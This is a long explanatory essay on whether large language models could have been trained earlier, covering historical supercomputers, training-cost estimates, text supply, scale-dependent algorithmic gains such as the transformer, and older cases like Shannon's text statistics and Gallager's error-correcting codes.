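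BlueGene/L had 32 terabytes of memory, far more than GPT-2 needed, but it was spread over 65,536 small computers, or nodes, with 512 megabytes each. GPT-2's weights, and the extra numbers that training keeps for each one, take up about 24 gigabytes. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 512 passages at a time. Doing the same on BlueGene/L would have meant dividing the work on each passage among 128 nodes, which would have been awkward to program but not hopelessly slow. At 25% utilisation, each update of the weights would have taken more than a minute, and the network could have exchanged the necessary data in roughly 3 to 15 seconds.

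Livermore used BlueGene/L for materials science and weapons research, so it fails the access test as clearly as ASCI Red did. But IBM had a smaller BlueGene at its own Watson research centre, which TOP500 ranked as the second-fastest computer in the world in June 2006. At 25% utilisation, it would have needed about 17 months to train GPT-2, and much less time to train a smaller model. IBM also had people who understood language models, because it had been working on statistical translation since the 1980s. *Parallel Deep Neural Network Training for Big Data on Blue Gene/Q* (Chung, Sainath and colleagues, 2014) describes how IBM researchers eventually trained neural networks on a later computer in the same line, but that was two years after AlexNet.

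### Sixteen million gaming cards

Epoch AI asked how large a model anyone could have trained with an unlimited budget on GTX 580s, the cards used to train AlexNet. In its simulation, 16 million cards performed 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. They would have cost about $5 billion, at around $300 each. Epoch AI describes the result as a model as big as GPT-4, which is probably an understatement. The roughly 20,000 A100 chips that it says GPT-4's developers used could not have reached even 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months at their maximum speed.

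The simulator divides the work 1,024 × 32 × 512 ways, which makes 16.8 million cards. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, so:

16.8 million × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 7.9 million s ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The run therefore needs only 48% utilisation. Epoch AI's settings imply at least 68%, and at that rate 12 million cards would be enough. The difference probably comes from rounding up to powers of two.

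So many cards might not be able to work together. The simulator uses a model from *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024). The three numbers above correspond to three ways of dividing the work, each with its own limit.

In data parallelism, 1,024 groups of cards each process different text and then combine their proposed changes to the weights. More groups need a larger batch of text per update. Beyond the *critical batch size*, enlarging the batch hardly improves the update, so extra groups add little.

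In pipeline parallelism, each of 32 stages holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. Later stages have nothing to do until the first results arrive. With p stages and a batch cut into m pieces, the simplest schedule leaves each card idle for this share of the time:

idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

With 32 stages and 32 pieces, the cards are idle 49% of the time. With 320 pieces the share falls to 9%, though each card then has to fetch the same weights from its memory more often. (Newer schedules can remove nearly all the idle time.)

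In tensor parallelism, 512 cards share each multiplication and exchange partial results at every layer. As developers add cards, each card does less calculation between exchanges, until the exchanges take up most of the time.

Data also has to move within a chip, between its memory and the circuits that do the multiplying. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, must multiply tables of about 900 by 900 numbers to run efficiently. The same formula gives about 50 by 50 for the GTX 580, because it calculates slowly relative to its memory speed. Slow cards can therefore work efficiently on much smaller pieces, which helps to explain how a 2012 card could support a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, even though H100s begin to lose efficiency at about 10²⁸.

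Epoch AI took most of its inputs from the GTX 580's datasheet but marked several as speculative: the highest utilisation the card could sustain (85%), the fixed delay for each matrix multiplication, and the delay for each message between cards. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also say that their model errs on the optimistic side, so the figure of 10²⁶ is best read as an upper limit.

### Titan, ENIAC and the price of 10²⁶ FLOP

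MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026) also assumes 10²⁶ FLOP, a round figure for one of Anthropic's largest models. Anthropic's smaller models may take much less. The company told Willison (2025) that training Claude Sonnet 3.7 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

FutureTech based its 2012 estimate on Titan, then the world's fastest supercomputer, with a maximum speed of 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. It assumed 25% utilisation, which was reasonable according to two AI models. Over a seven-year life, Titan would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The machine cost $97 million and its electricity about $30 million. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take 67 such lifetimes and cost $8.5 billion, or about $12 billion in 2026 dollars.

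For 2026, FutureTech assumed that a developer rents H100s at $1.50 an hour and achieves 40% of their 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The run takes 70 million chip-hours and costs $105 million.

ENIAC, completed in 1946, performed about 500 operations per second. Running continuously for nine years, it would have performed 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, at a cost of $487,000 for the machine and about $237,000 for electricity. At that price, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $9 × 10²¹ in today's money, or about 70 million times the world's current annual economic output.

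The cost fell by a factor of about 720 billion between ENIAC and Titan, and by a factor of 114 between Titan and 2026. FutureTech gives the first factor as 719 trillion, which doesn't match the costs it reports, and then says that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times as much as investment before 2012. With the correct factor, hardware efficiency grew less than twice as much as investment.

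The correction does little to weaken FutureTech's main claim, because its "investment" seems to mean total training compute, which already includes the effect of cheaper hardware. This reading is based on the growth rates FutureTech assumes, which are 1.5-fold a year until 2012 and 4.3-fold a year since. Growing 4.3-fold a year from AlexNet's 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, training compute would reach about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026. If the reading is right, cheaper hardware explains nearly all the growth in compute before 2012, and higher spending explains most of it since.

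### Why $5 billion and $12 billion are not comparable

The two estimates for 2012 look fairly close, but this is a coincidence. Epoch AI charged the full purchase price of the cards to one three-month run. FutureTech charged the run only for its share of Titan's working life, and three months is a twenty-eighth of seven years. The two sets of hardware look very different when a developer has to buy them:

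| | GTX 580 | Titan |
|---|---|---|
| Price per 10¹² FLOP/s of maximum speed | $190 | $3,600 |
| Utilisation | 48% | 25% |
| Needed for a three-month run | 16.8 million cards | 1,880 machines |
| Purchase price | $5 billion | $182 billion |
| Published cost of the run | $5 billion | $12 billion |

Some of the price gap is real, because Titan's $97 million bought a working computer, with processors, memory and a fast network, while Epoch AI counted only the cards. But some of it comes from different measures of speed. Titan's figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, which physicists often need and neural networks don't. The GTX 580 is only an eighth as fast at 64 bits as at the 32 bits Epoch AI assumed. Titan's GPUs were about three times as fast at 32 bits as at 64, so FutureTech's $12 billion might have been nearer $4 billion.

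### Was there enough text?

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages, or roughly 7 billion words. Google almost certainly could have collected that much in 2005, though one reader of dynomight's post doubted that anyone could have. In 2006, Google researchers Franz and Brants announced in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* that they had processed just over a trillion words from public web pages.

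Much of Google's trillion words was repetition. *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl* (Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen, 2014) reports that removing duplicate lines from a later collection eliminated about 80% of the English text. The line "Add to" alone appeared 1.4 billion times. A similar cut would have left Google with about 200 billion words, nearly 30 times the amount needed to train GPT-2.

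People outside Google had less text to work with. Franz and Brants published only counts of short word sequences, and left out five-word sequences that appeared fewer than 40 times, so nobody could reconstruct the original pages. The other commonly used collections held at most a few billion words. Choosing good pages would also have been a problem. OpenAI used pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved, but Reddit only opened in 2005.

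By 2013 anyone could get the text for GPT-2. Buck and colleagues extracted 975 billion English tokens from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs far more. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, and a common rule, from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, is to use about 20 tokens per weight. With N weights:

6 × N × 20N = 10²⁶, so N ≈ 0.9 trillion weights and 20N ≈ 18 trillion tokens

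That is almost 19 times what Buck and colleagues had. A developer could have repeated the text or collected more, but the large 2012 run would probably have lacked enough text even if somebody had bought the cards.

### Power, breakdowns and failed experiments

A GTX 580 draws up to 244 watts, so 16.8 million of them would have needed about 4.1 gigawatts, the output of roughly four large nuclear reactors. At FutureTech's electricity price for 2012, running them for three months would have cost another $540 million. BlueGene/L drew 1.4 megawatts, and its electricity for 165 days would have cost about $340,000 at the same price.

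Hardware failures would have been a worse problem. Moreira and Salapura point out that a BlueGene/L with 32 times as many nodes would fail 32 times as often. If the average graphics card worked for ten years before failing, a cluster of 16.8 million would lose one every 19 seconds. Developers would have needed software that kept the training run going through constant failures, and Epoch AI's estimate doesn't account for this.

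Nvidia would also have had to make enough chips. In 2020, *Are we in an AI overhang?* estimated that the chips for GPT-3 were equivalent to about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, and warned that a few companies attempting projects 100 times larger could use up the supply.

All three calculations cover one successful run by people who already know the method. In 2005 nobody had the transformer (2017) or Adam (2014), the rule that most developers now use to adjust the weights. Finding such methods takes many experiments, most of which fail. At 165 days per run, the owners of BlueGene/L could have made two full-size attempts a year.

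### Gold Island

Dynomight accepts that the methods were missing and that Livermore cared about nuclear weapons, but thinks these answers don't explain why nobody had invented the methods or why nobody was building giant computers for language models.

The post attributes the delay to uncertainty about the reward. The Romans never explored the Atlantic because, as far as they knew, it held nothing worth having. If they had found a chest of gold labelled as coming from an Atlantic island, they might well have learned to build better ships. In 1961, the US government could commit huge sums to the distant goal of a Moon landing because it knew the physics and was sure it wanted the result. In 2000, nobody knew how to improve language models, what that would cost, how long it would take or how good the models would become, so researchers could justify only small steps.

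By a rough calculation, 165 days of BlueGene/L's time cost about $19 million, if we spread the machine's price over seven years as FutureTech did for Titan. A sponsor who gave the project a 1% chance of success would have needed a payoff of more than $1.9 billion to justify it. Once somebody has shown that the method works, a payoff of little more than $19 million is enough.

Dynomight also imagines that civilisation collapses and its descendants eventually rebuild the technology of 2005. All they remember about language models is that 10²¹ FLOP and a huge amount of text will produce a useful one. Dynomight thinks they would probably build it sooner than we did, but calls this debatable. Dynomight concludes that a public demonstration reveals more than the technical details do.

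The response to GPT-2 and GPT-3 only partly supports this. Google, which had invented the transformer, trained one eight times larger than GPT-2 within about half a year, according to a commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?*. But the writer Gwern recalls that GPT-3 met "remarkably little interest from researchers" on its release in May 2020. In the same comment thread, Gwern argued that OpenAI's rivals had plenty of money but lacked "the courage of their convictions". About two years later, a reply there said that Google's laboratories had moved enormously towards larger models. The demonstration seems to have persuaded others to build larger models, but some of the people best placed to understand it took a year or two to act.

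### Cheap computing as the source of ideas

FutureTech argues that better methods and more data result from cheap computing. Many of the basic ideas are old. Frank Rosenblatt was discussing deep networks by 1962, and in 1990 Jeffrey Elman proposed a neural network that predicts the next word. FutureTech suggests that with faster machines, researchers would have gotten impressive results earlier, learned which ideas were promising, and attracted more people and money. The supply of text also depends on computing. The web filled with text because hundreds of millions of people could afford computers, and turning printed books into usable text takes character-recognition software, which improves with compute.

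An experiment from the period fits this account well. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003), Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues trained a neural network on 14 million words of news. Five passes through the text took three weeks on 40 processors. The network did about 8% better on a standard measure of prediction than the best rival method, an *n-gram* model, which counts how often short word sequences occur and predicts the next word from the previous few. The network had not begun to overfit when training stopped, so more training would probably have helped.

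The run took roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, based on the operation counts in the paper, which is about a 200,000th of dynomight's figure for GPT-2. BlueGene/L could have done it in little more than a minute at 25% utilisation. Researchers able to try hundreds of such networks a day might have learned much sooner what larger ones could do. But an 8% improvement gave nobody a reason to spend $19 million on a model that needed 200,000 times as much computation.

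Google is the hardest case for both accounts to explain. It had the text, large data centres and a translation service that needed better language models, but it used the data for n-gram models. It was also willing to work at large scale. Franz and Brants wrote that they had increased their data tenfold three times over because more data kept helping, and the following year colleagues published a paper titled *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*.

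Cost probably explains much of that choice. Buck and colleagues built an n-gram model from 535 billion tokens in 8.2 days on a single machine. At the speed Bengio and colleagues achieved, training their network on a trillion words would have taken about 4,000 years. Google could have bought more processors and used less text, but with the methods of 2006 it had little reason to expect a better return. This favours FutureTech's view for the mid-2000s, when compute was scarce enough that even a rich company had reason to choose simpler methods.

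### Which dates are plausible

By 2012, hardware cost is a much weaker explanation for why no one had trained a GPT-2. About 250 GTX 580s could have trained it in three months, at the 33% utilisation that OpenAI assumed for AlexNet. The cards would have cost about $75,000, and the training text was free a year later. FutureTech's own method gives a similar cost of about $120,000 for 10²¹ FLOP on Titan. GPT-3, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would have required roughly 75,000 cards costing $23 million, which a large technology company could easily have afforded.

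Given the full recipe, IBM, Google or a national laboratory could plausibly have trained GPT-2 in about 2006. In about 2013, a well-funded university group could plausibly have trained GPT-2, and a large company could plausibly have trained GPT-3. Dynomight's survivors, who know only that the goal is reachable, would have to find the recipe first. They would probably succeed between 2006 and the late 2010s, and nobody has a good way to narrow that range.

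According to FutureTech's account, large language models could not have been trained much earlier than they were. Cheap GPUs revived neural networks in 2012, the researchers and money that followed produced the transformer in 2017, and GPT-2 came in 2019. Neither account makes it plausible that a model could have been trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2012, because nobody had enough text or would have spent $5 billion based on AlexNet's results.

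## Would later methods have worked on earlier, smaller machines?

Researchers usually measure the gain from a new AI method on recent machines. Applying that gain to an old machine assumes that it is the same at every scale. The transformer, for example, could realistically reduce the compute needed for a large modern training run by a factor of 370, but by only a factor of 6 for a run that an old machine could manage. At the historical rate of CPU improvement, the first factor equals about 20 years of hardware progress and the second equals six. The modern figure would therefore overstate how much earlier the method could have worked.

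### Two early estimates

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They trained public versions of well-known networks until the right label was among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs. GoogLeNet (2014) needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, ShuffleNet (2017) 21 times less, and EfficientNet (2019) 44 times less. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 16 months. Most of EfficientNet's gain came from needing only 1/22 as many passes through the training photographs as AlexNet.

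This gain does apply to smaller machines. The target accuracy stayed at AlexNet's level, and each later network reached it with less computation than AlexNet. EfficientNet would have needed about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, 1/44 of AlexNet's 4.9 × 10¹⁷. An ordinary 2005 processor might have trained it to that level in 70 days, compared with about 3,100 days for AlexNet. The 70-day figure is probably optimistic because it leaves out the computation used in the automated search through many designs that produced EfficientNet. ImageNet, the training data, also didn't exist until 2009.

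The factor of 44 depends on how long the AlexNet team trained. After 62 of its 90 passes, the network had already reached 99.6% of its final accuracy, and a comparison from that point would have given a factor of 30. Hernandez and Brown still think 44 is too low as a measure of progress since 2012, because it leaves out AlexNet's own advance over earlier systems.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted a formula to published results for 231 models. They measured each model by its *loss*, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. In simplified form, their formula is:

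loss = A / (N × gᵗ)^α + B / (D × hᵗ)^β

Here N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and t the number of years since a starting date. Each year of progress in methods has the same effect as multiplying every model's size by g and its number of training tokens by h, so the formula assumes that progress helps small and large models by the same factor.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months. Extending a similar rate from 2014 to 2023 gave the 22,000-fold gain mentioned earlier, which later papers often quote for 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive and pointed out that their data contained no gain as large as 10,000-fold. The 95% range for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, which over nine years means a gain of anywhere from 17 million-fold down to 190-fold.

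They also warned that recent methods might bring little or no benefit at much smaller scales. They could not tell from their data, because better methods and larger budgets had arrived together, as they did in chess, and their effects were hard to separate in the published results. Some versions of the formula that let the exponents α and β change over time, which would make the gain depend on scale, predicted the results almost as well.

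### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate them by experiment in a paper released in November 2025 and later revised. They started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. This is a very easy target, because a model with that loss is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens.

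| Newer component | Gain |
|---|---|
| Method for keeping signals between layers in a steady range | 1.87 |
| Rule for adjusting the weights (AdamW instead of the simpler SGD) | 1.67 |
| Way of telling the model the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| Function inside each neuron | 1.17 |
| Schedule for the size of the adjustments | less than 1.05 |

These gains don't simply multiply. The researchers expected a 3.55-fold gain from four of the changes together but measured only a 1.33-fold gain. They compare the problem to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributed.

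Switching completely from an LSTM to the modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain at this scale. For improvements they could not test well, Gundlach and colleagues took rough figures from other research: 2 for *mixture-of-experts* designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better training data, and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Even if all four gains multiply fully, the total is 76, far below 22,000.

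### Why the transformer's lead grows

The missing gains could exist only at larger scales. To test this, the team trained transformers of up to 29 million weights and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million on web text, and fitted a curve to the best results of each. They subtracted 1.9 from the loss first, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can get below some minimum. With C as training compute in FLOP, the curves are:

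transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Ten times the compute removes 19% of the avoidable loss for a transformer and 14% for an LSTM. To find the transformer's gain f(C) over an LSTM trained with compute C, we give the transformer C/f and set the two losses equal:

86.2 × (C/f)^(−0.093) = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

f(C) ≈ 0.00024 × C^0.28

The exponent 0.28 is 1 − 0.067/0.093. If the two curves had the same exponent, it would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale. As it is, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's gain by about 1.9. The formula gives these values:

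| Compute used by the LSTM (FLOP) | Comparable computation | Transformer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10¹³ | A typical 1990s workstation running for a month | 1.4 |
| 5 × 10¹⁵ | The neural language model of Bengio and colleagues (2003) | 6 |
| 10¹⁸ | Twice AlexNet's training run | 26 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | The 2023 budget that Gundlach and colleagues assumed | 370 |

The published gains are slightly higher than those the formula gives, probably because of rounding. They rise from 7.9 to 29 across the tested range and reach about 77 at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared.

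The first two rows of the table are only a guide, because they lie below the range of the fitted curves, which starts at 10¹⁶ FLOP. They suggest that a researcher with one workstation in the 1990s would have seen little advantage from the transformer, and perhaps none. Bengio's group, with 40 processors, could have gained about a factor of six. The transformer would have been far more valuable on a machine like BlueGene/L. If the curves continue that far, an LSTM would need more than 1,000 times GPT-2's compute to match it.

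The second scale-dependent improvement is a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on model size. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.4 times as many weights and 1.9 times as much text. The later Chinchilla study found that both should grow about equally. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the two rules work equally well at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a developer with that much compute in 2005 would have gained nothing from the newer rule. Its gain is 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

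### How firm is the reconstruction?

At the 2023 budget, the team estimates a gain of 352 from replacing LSTMs with early transformers, 3.7 from the new rule for dividing compute and 2.6 from everything else it included. These multiply to a total gain of about 3,360. The first two factors alone multiply to about 1,300. Shares of a product make sense only on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding:

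ln 1,300 / ln 3,360 ≈ 7.2 / 8.1 ≈ 88%

Two improvements account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, and both need large machines. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues suggest that ten years of better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain, compared with 32-fold from hardware under Moore's law. At that scale, methods may have advanced no faster than hardware.

The total of 3,360 is much less certain than the general pattern. The largest transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the usual rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token, and the 2023 budget is 65,000 times that. When the researchers made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent improvements still made up most of the total.

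Earlier figures from the same project still circulate. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the scale-dependent share at 91% for the larger compute budgets of 2025. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) compares that version's total gain of 21,400 with its gain of 155 when compute is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the 155 comes from the transformer.

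The experiments could be biased in either direction. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Longer passages might widen it, because the team trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and Ho and colleagues note that transformers may be better suited to long ones. Mixture-of-experts designs may also depend on scale. The reconstruction gives them a constant gain of 2, but Forethought cites one study that estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20 at 10²⁰, and in both the gain grows with compute. The estimates differ widely, but either would raise the scale-dependent share.

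Anson Ho, first author of the 22,000-fold estimate, discussed the new results in Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026) and largely accepted the point about scale, with some smaller objections.

The choice of old method also matters. If a mixture-of-experts design always doubles a transformer's efficiency, the efficiency of a series of ever larger transformers with that design rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary transformers, the efficiency of the same models stays at a factor of two. Anyone estimating how far methods have outrun hardware therefore has to specify the old method as well as the scale.

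### Methods that nobody looked for

All of this concerns methods that researchers actually found, and they found them while their machines were growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets out an extreme version of scale dependence:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 increases capability from 50 to 100, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until compute grows too. The paper questions whether this has to hold in a world with fixed compute. Researchers there could not test methods for larger machines and might improve small training runs instead, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

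According to the same paper, the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That loss is a fixed and now very modest target. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of only a factor of 1.33 from four changes made to the transformer since 2017. The two figures are hard to compare, because better data and better use of the chips can also shorten training time. But the 700-fold fall does suggest that a lot of progress is possible at modest scales when people aim for it.

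The argument is weaker for the past than for an imagined future with fixed compute. Researchers in the 1990s had only small machines and good reason to look for methods that suited those machines, and the LSTM, published in 1997, was one of the results. But they lacked the fast testing that helped Karpathy improve the 1989 digit reader. More good small-scale methods probably existed, but searching for them might have required the larger machines of later decades.

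Gwern made a much stronger claim for the transformer in a 2021 online discussion, arguing that older recurrent networks, including the LSTM, could not make good use of large amounts of compute. In his view, without the transformer, OpenAI might have spent $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3 and seen little improvement, and the field might have stayed with models of under 100 million weights. In that case, each year without the transformer would have added to the compute it could eventually use.

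Christiano replied that nobody can observe what researchers would have done instead. LSTMs combined with *attention*, the mechanism at the centre of the transformer, were already popular when the transformer appeared, so something similar might well have followed. The later experiments support Gwern's claim about the growing gap, but the LSTMs in them improved steadily with compute and showed no sign that they would stop improving. However, those LSTMs were tiny, and Gwern was talking about models thousands of times larger.

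A growing gap also affects how long a method is likely to stay undiscovered. Researchers may drop a scale-dependent method that gives disappointing results at small scales, but its advantage becomes hard to miss at large scales. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built transformer might then beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and somebody would surely notice. On this view, a long wait for such a method is most likely while machines are too small to show its value, which is also when the delay matters least.

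### Estimates for recent models

Models released since 2022 seem to show large gains at small scales, which looks like evidence against all this. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and split the differences between models into four parts:

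log-odds of a right answer = compute + release period + company + remainder

Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, so dividing any other effect by 0.79 gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would have matched it. Progress shared by all developers between early 2023 and late 2024 had the same effect as using 7.5 times the compute. Differences between companies were larger. Microsoft got about 61 times as much out of its compute as the average small developer, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much. Models from the same company also varied greatly. After allowing for company and release date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

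For the best models, compute mattered more than methods. The compute of the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, and compute accounted for 77% of the top score at the start of the period and 88% at the end. Methods made a bigger difference at lower scores. The compute needed to score 15% (after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold among the major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

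Annual rates of progress vary widely, depending on what the researchers held fixed:

| Source | What the estimate measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 | about 3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstructed gain as budgets grew, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Average progress shared by all developers, 2023–2024 | about 3.5 |

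Two other estimates lie outside this range. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates progress at about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year, but it tracks only the most efficient model at each level of capability and includes improvements made after the main training run. Both could be right, but the first bears much more directly on what an unchanged machine could have done.

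The falls that Mertens and colleagues report are weak evidence about old hardware, for two reasons. First, their "small" models are small only by current standards. The most efficient model from a major developer to reach 15% used about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than twice the estimate for GPT-2 and over 10,000 times the largest run in the experiments with LSTMs. Second, their formula, like Ho's, applies the same factor for shared progress to models of every size, so it cannot show whether the gain shrinks on smaller machines.

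Some of the efficiency may also depend indirectly on large machines. The researchers list high-quality datasets and *teacher models* among the possible sources of a company's advantage. A teacher is an existing model, usually a larger one, whose answers are used to train a new model. The compute used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the new model's total. If a small model's score depends on a teacher, an old machine that could train the small model could not have produced that score until a bigger machine had trained the teacher.

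## When did methods wait for machines instead?

In 1948, Claude Shannon described how to predict text from statistics, and by 1960 Robert Gallager had designed an excellent family of error-correcting codes. Practical uses for both came decades later. Both methods needed faster machines, but faster machines alone were not enough.

### Shannon's text statistics

Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) treated English as a sequence in which each letter or word depends on the ones before it. The n-gram models that Google later used rest on the same idea. For example, in "the cat sat on the mat and the cat slept", "cat" follows "the" two times out of three, so the probability of "cat" after "the" is 2/3. Counting what follows longer sequences gives better predictions.

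The same paper introduced entropy, the average uncertainty about the next symbol in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

After "the" in the example, H is 0.92 bits, slightly less than the uncertainty of a coin toss. MIT FutureTech points out that the loss researchers report for today's language models is closely related to H.

Shannon did his counting by hand. He picked a letter from a book, opened the book at another page, read until the letter appeared again and wrote down the letter that followed it. The same procedure with pairs of words produced text that was almost grammatical for several words at a time. He went no further because the labour would have been enormous. In 1951 he had people guess the next letter of a passage, and estimated from their guesses that English carries 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter, compared with 4.75 if the 26 letters and the space were equally likely. He therefore knew that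 long contexts would make the next letter much easier to predict, but he had no way to count them.

The counting takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory. Three letters can form 19,683 possible sequences, counting the space as a letter. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million possible pairs and a trillion possible triples. ENIAC's working memory held twenty numbers. The IBM 7090, a large scientific computer of 1959, held 32,768, enough for the letter triples but not for a useful table of word pairs. Most possible pairs never occur, and a program could have kept the rest on tape, but someone also had to type in the text. The Brown Corpus of 1964, an early collection of English for computers, had only a million words.

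FutureTech dates IBM's Candide, a statistical translation system, to 1988. Candide learned from the records of the Canadian parliament, which were just large enough to train it. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, which used related statistical methods to recognise several thousand spoken words. According to *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Sphinx II needed a 15-MIPS workstation and another 100 MIPS of special circuitry.

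Doubts about the method caused part of the forty-year wait. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that word statistics could not explain grammar, and many researchers lost interest in them. IBM's speech group was using such statistics by the 1970s, so well-equipped laboratories could have started earlier than most did.

### Gallager's codes

Noise on a telephone line or radio link turns some ones into zeros and some zeros into ones. Senders protect a message by adding extra bits. Shannon proved in 1948 that if noise flips each bit with probability p, the message can make up at most this share of the bits sent:

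C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With 7% of bits flipped, C is 0.63. At rates below C, codes exist that make errors as rare as the sender likes, but Shannon didn't show how to find them. These codes also need long blocks, and Gallager (1963), in *Low-Density Parity-Check Codes*, named decoding those blocks as the main obstacle. If half the bits in a 504-bit block carry the message, there are 2²⁵², or about 7 × 10⁷⁵, valid blocks, which is too many for any receiver to compare with what it received.

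Gallager's codes make the receiver's job much easier by using many small checks, each requiring a few bits to contain an even number of ones. In one of his examples, a block has 20 bits, each check covers four bits, and each bit belongs to three checks. If noise flips the first bit, all three of its checks fail, while no other bit has more than one failed check. The receiver can flip the bit with three failed checks and test again.

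His better decoder uses probabilities. Suppose a check covers bit d and three others, which have probabilities P₁, P₂ and P₃ of being ones. The probability that those three contain an even number of ones is:

(1 + (1 − 2P₁)(1 − 2P₂)(1 − 2P₃)) / 2

Say that noise flips 10% of bits, and the receiver gets a one for d and zeros for all nine bits that share a check with it. Each of the nine has a 10% chance of really being a one, so the formula gives (1 + 0.8³)/2 = 0.756. Each check therefore favours d = 0 by about 3.1 to 1. The received one favours d = 1 by 9 to 1. Together, the three checks outweigh it:

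3.1 × 3.1 × 3.1 ÷ 9 ≈ 3.3

The odds that d is a zero are now 3.3 to 1, a probability of 77%. The decoder does this for every bit, then repeats the process with the new probabilities until nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1.

The decoding work per bit in each round doesn't grow with the length of the block, but it was still far too much for the computers of the time. An IBM 7090, which cost nearly $3 million, took about 0.1 seconds per round for a block of about 500 bits. If a block takes ten rounds and half of it is message, the machine decodes 250 message bits per second. Gallager mentions a rival method that had already achieved about 7,500 bits per second over a telephone circuit. An article from the National Academies estimates that using the codes would have taken thousands of that era's computers.

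At the historical rate of CPU improvement, computing that cost $3 million in 1962 would have cost about $300 in 1993. The high price explains why nobody sold products based on the codes in the 1960s, but not why so few people studied them in the 1980s, when simulating them was cheap. *Channel Coding*, a history of the field by Costello and Forney, calls the codes much too complex for the technology of the 1960s and 1970s, and says researchers largely forgot them for more than 30 years.

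Gallager's book even contained evidence that should have attracted attention. Many specialists believed that no simple decoder could work at rates above the "computational cutoff rate". With 7% of bits flipped, that cutoff is about 0.41, well below Shannon's limit of 0.63. Gallager used the 7090 to calculate that one of his codes could handle that much noise at a rate of 0.5. He pointed out that this disproved the belief. Yet according to MIT News, the codes that researchers proposed over the following decades tended not to get past the same cutoff.

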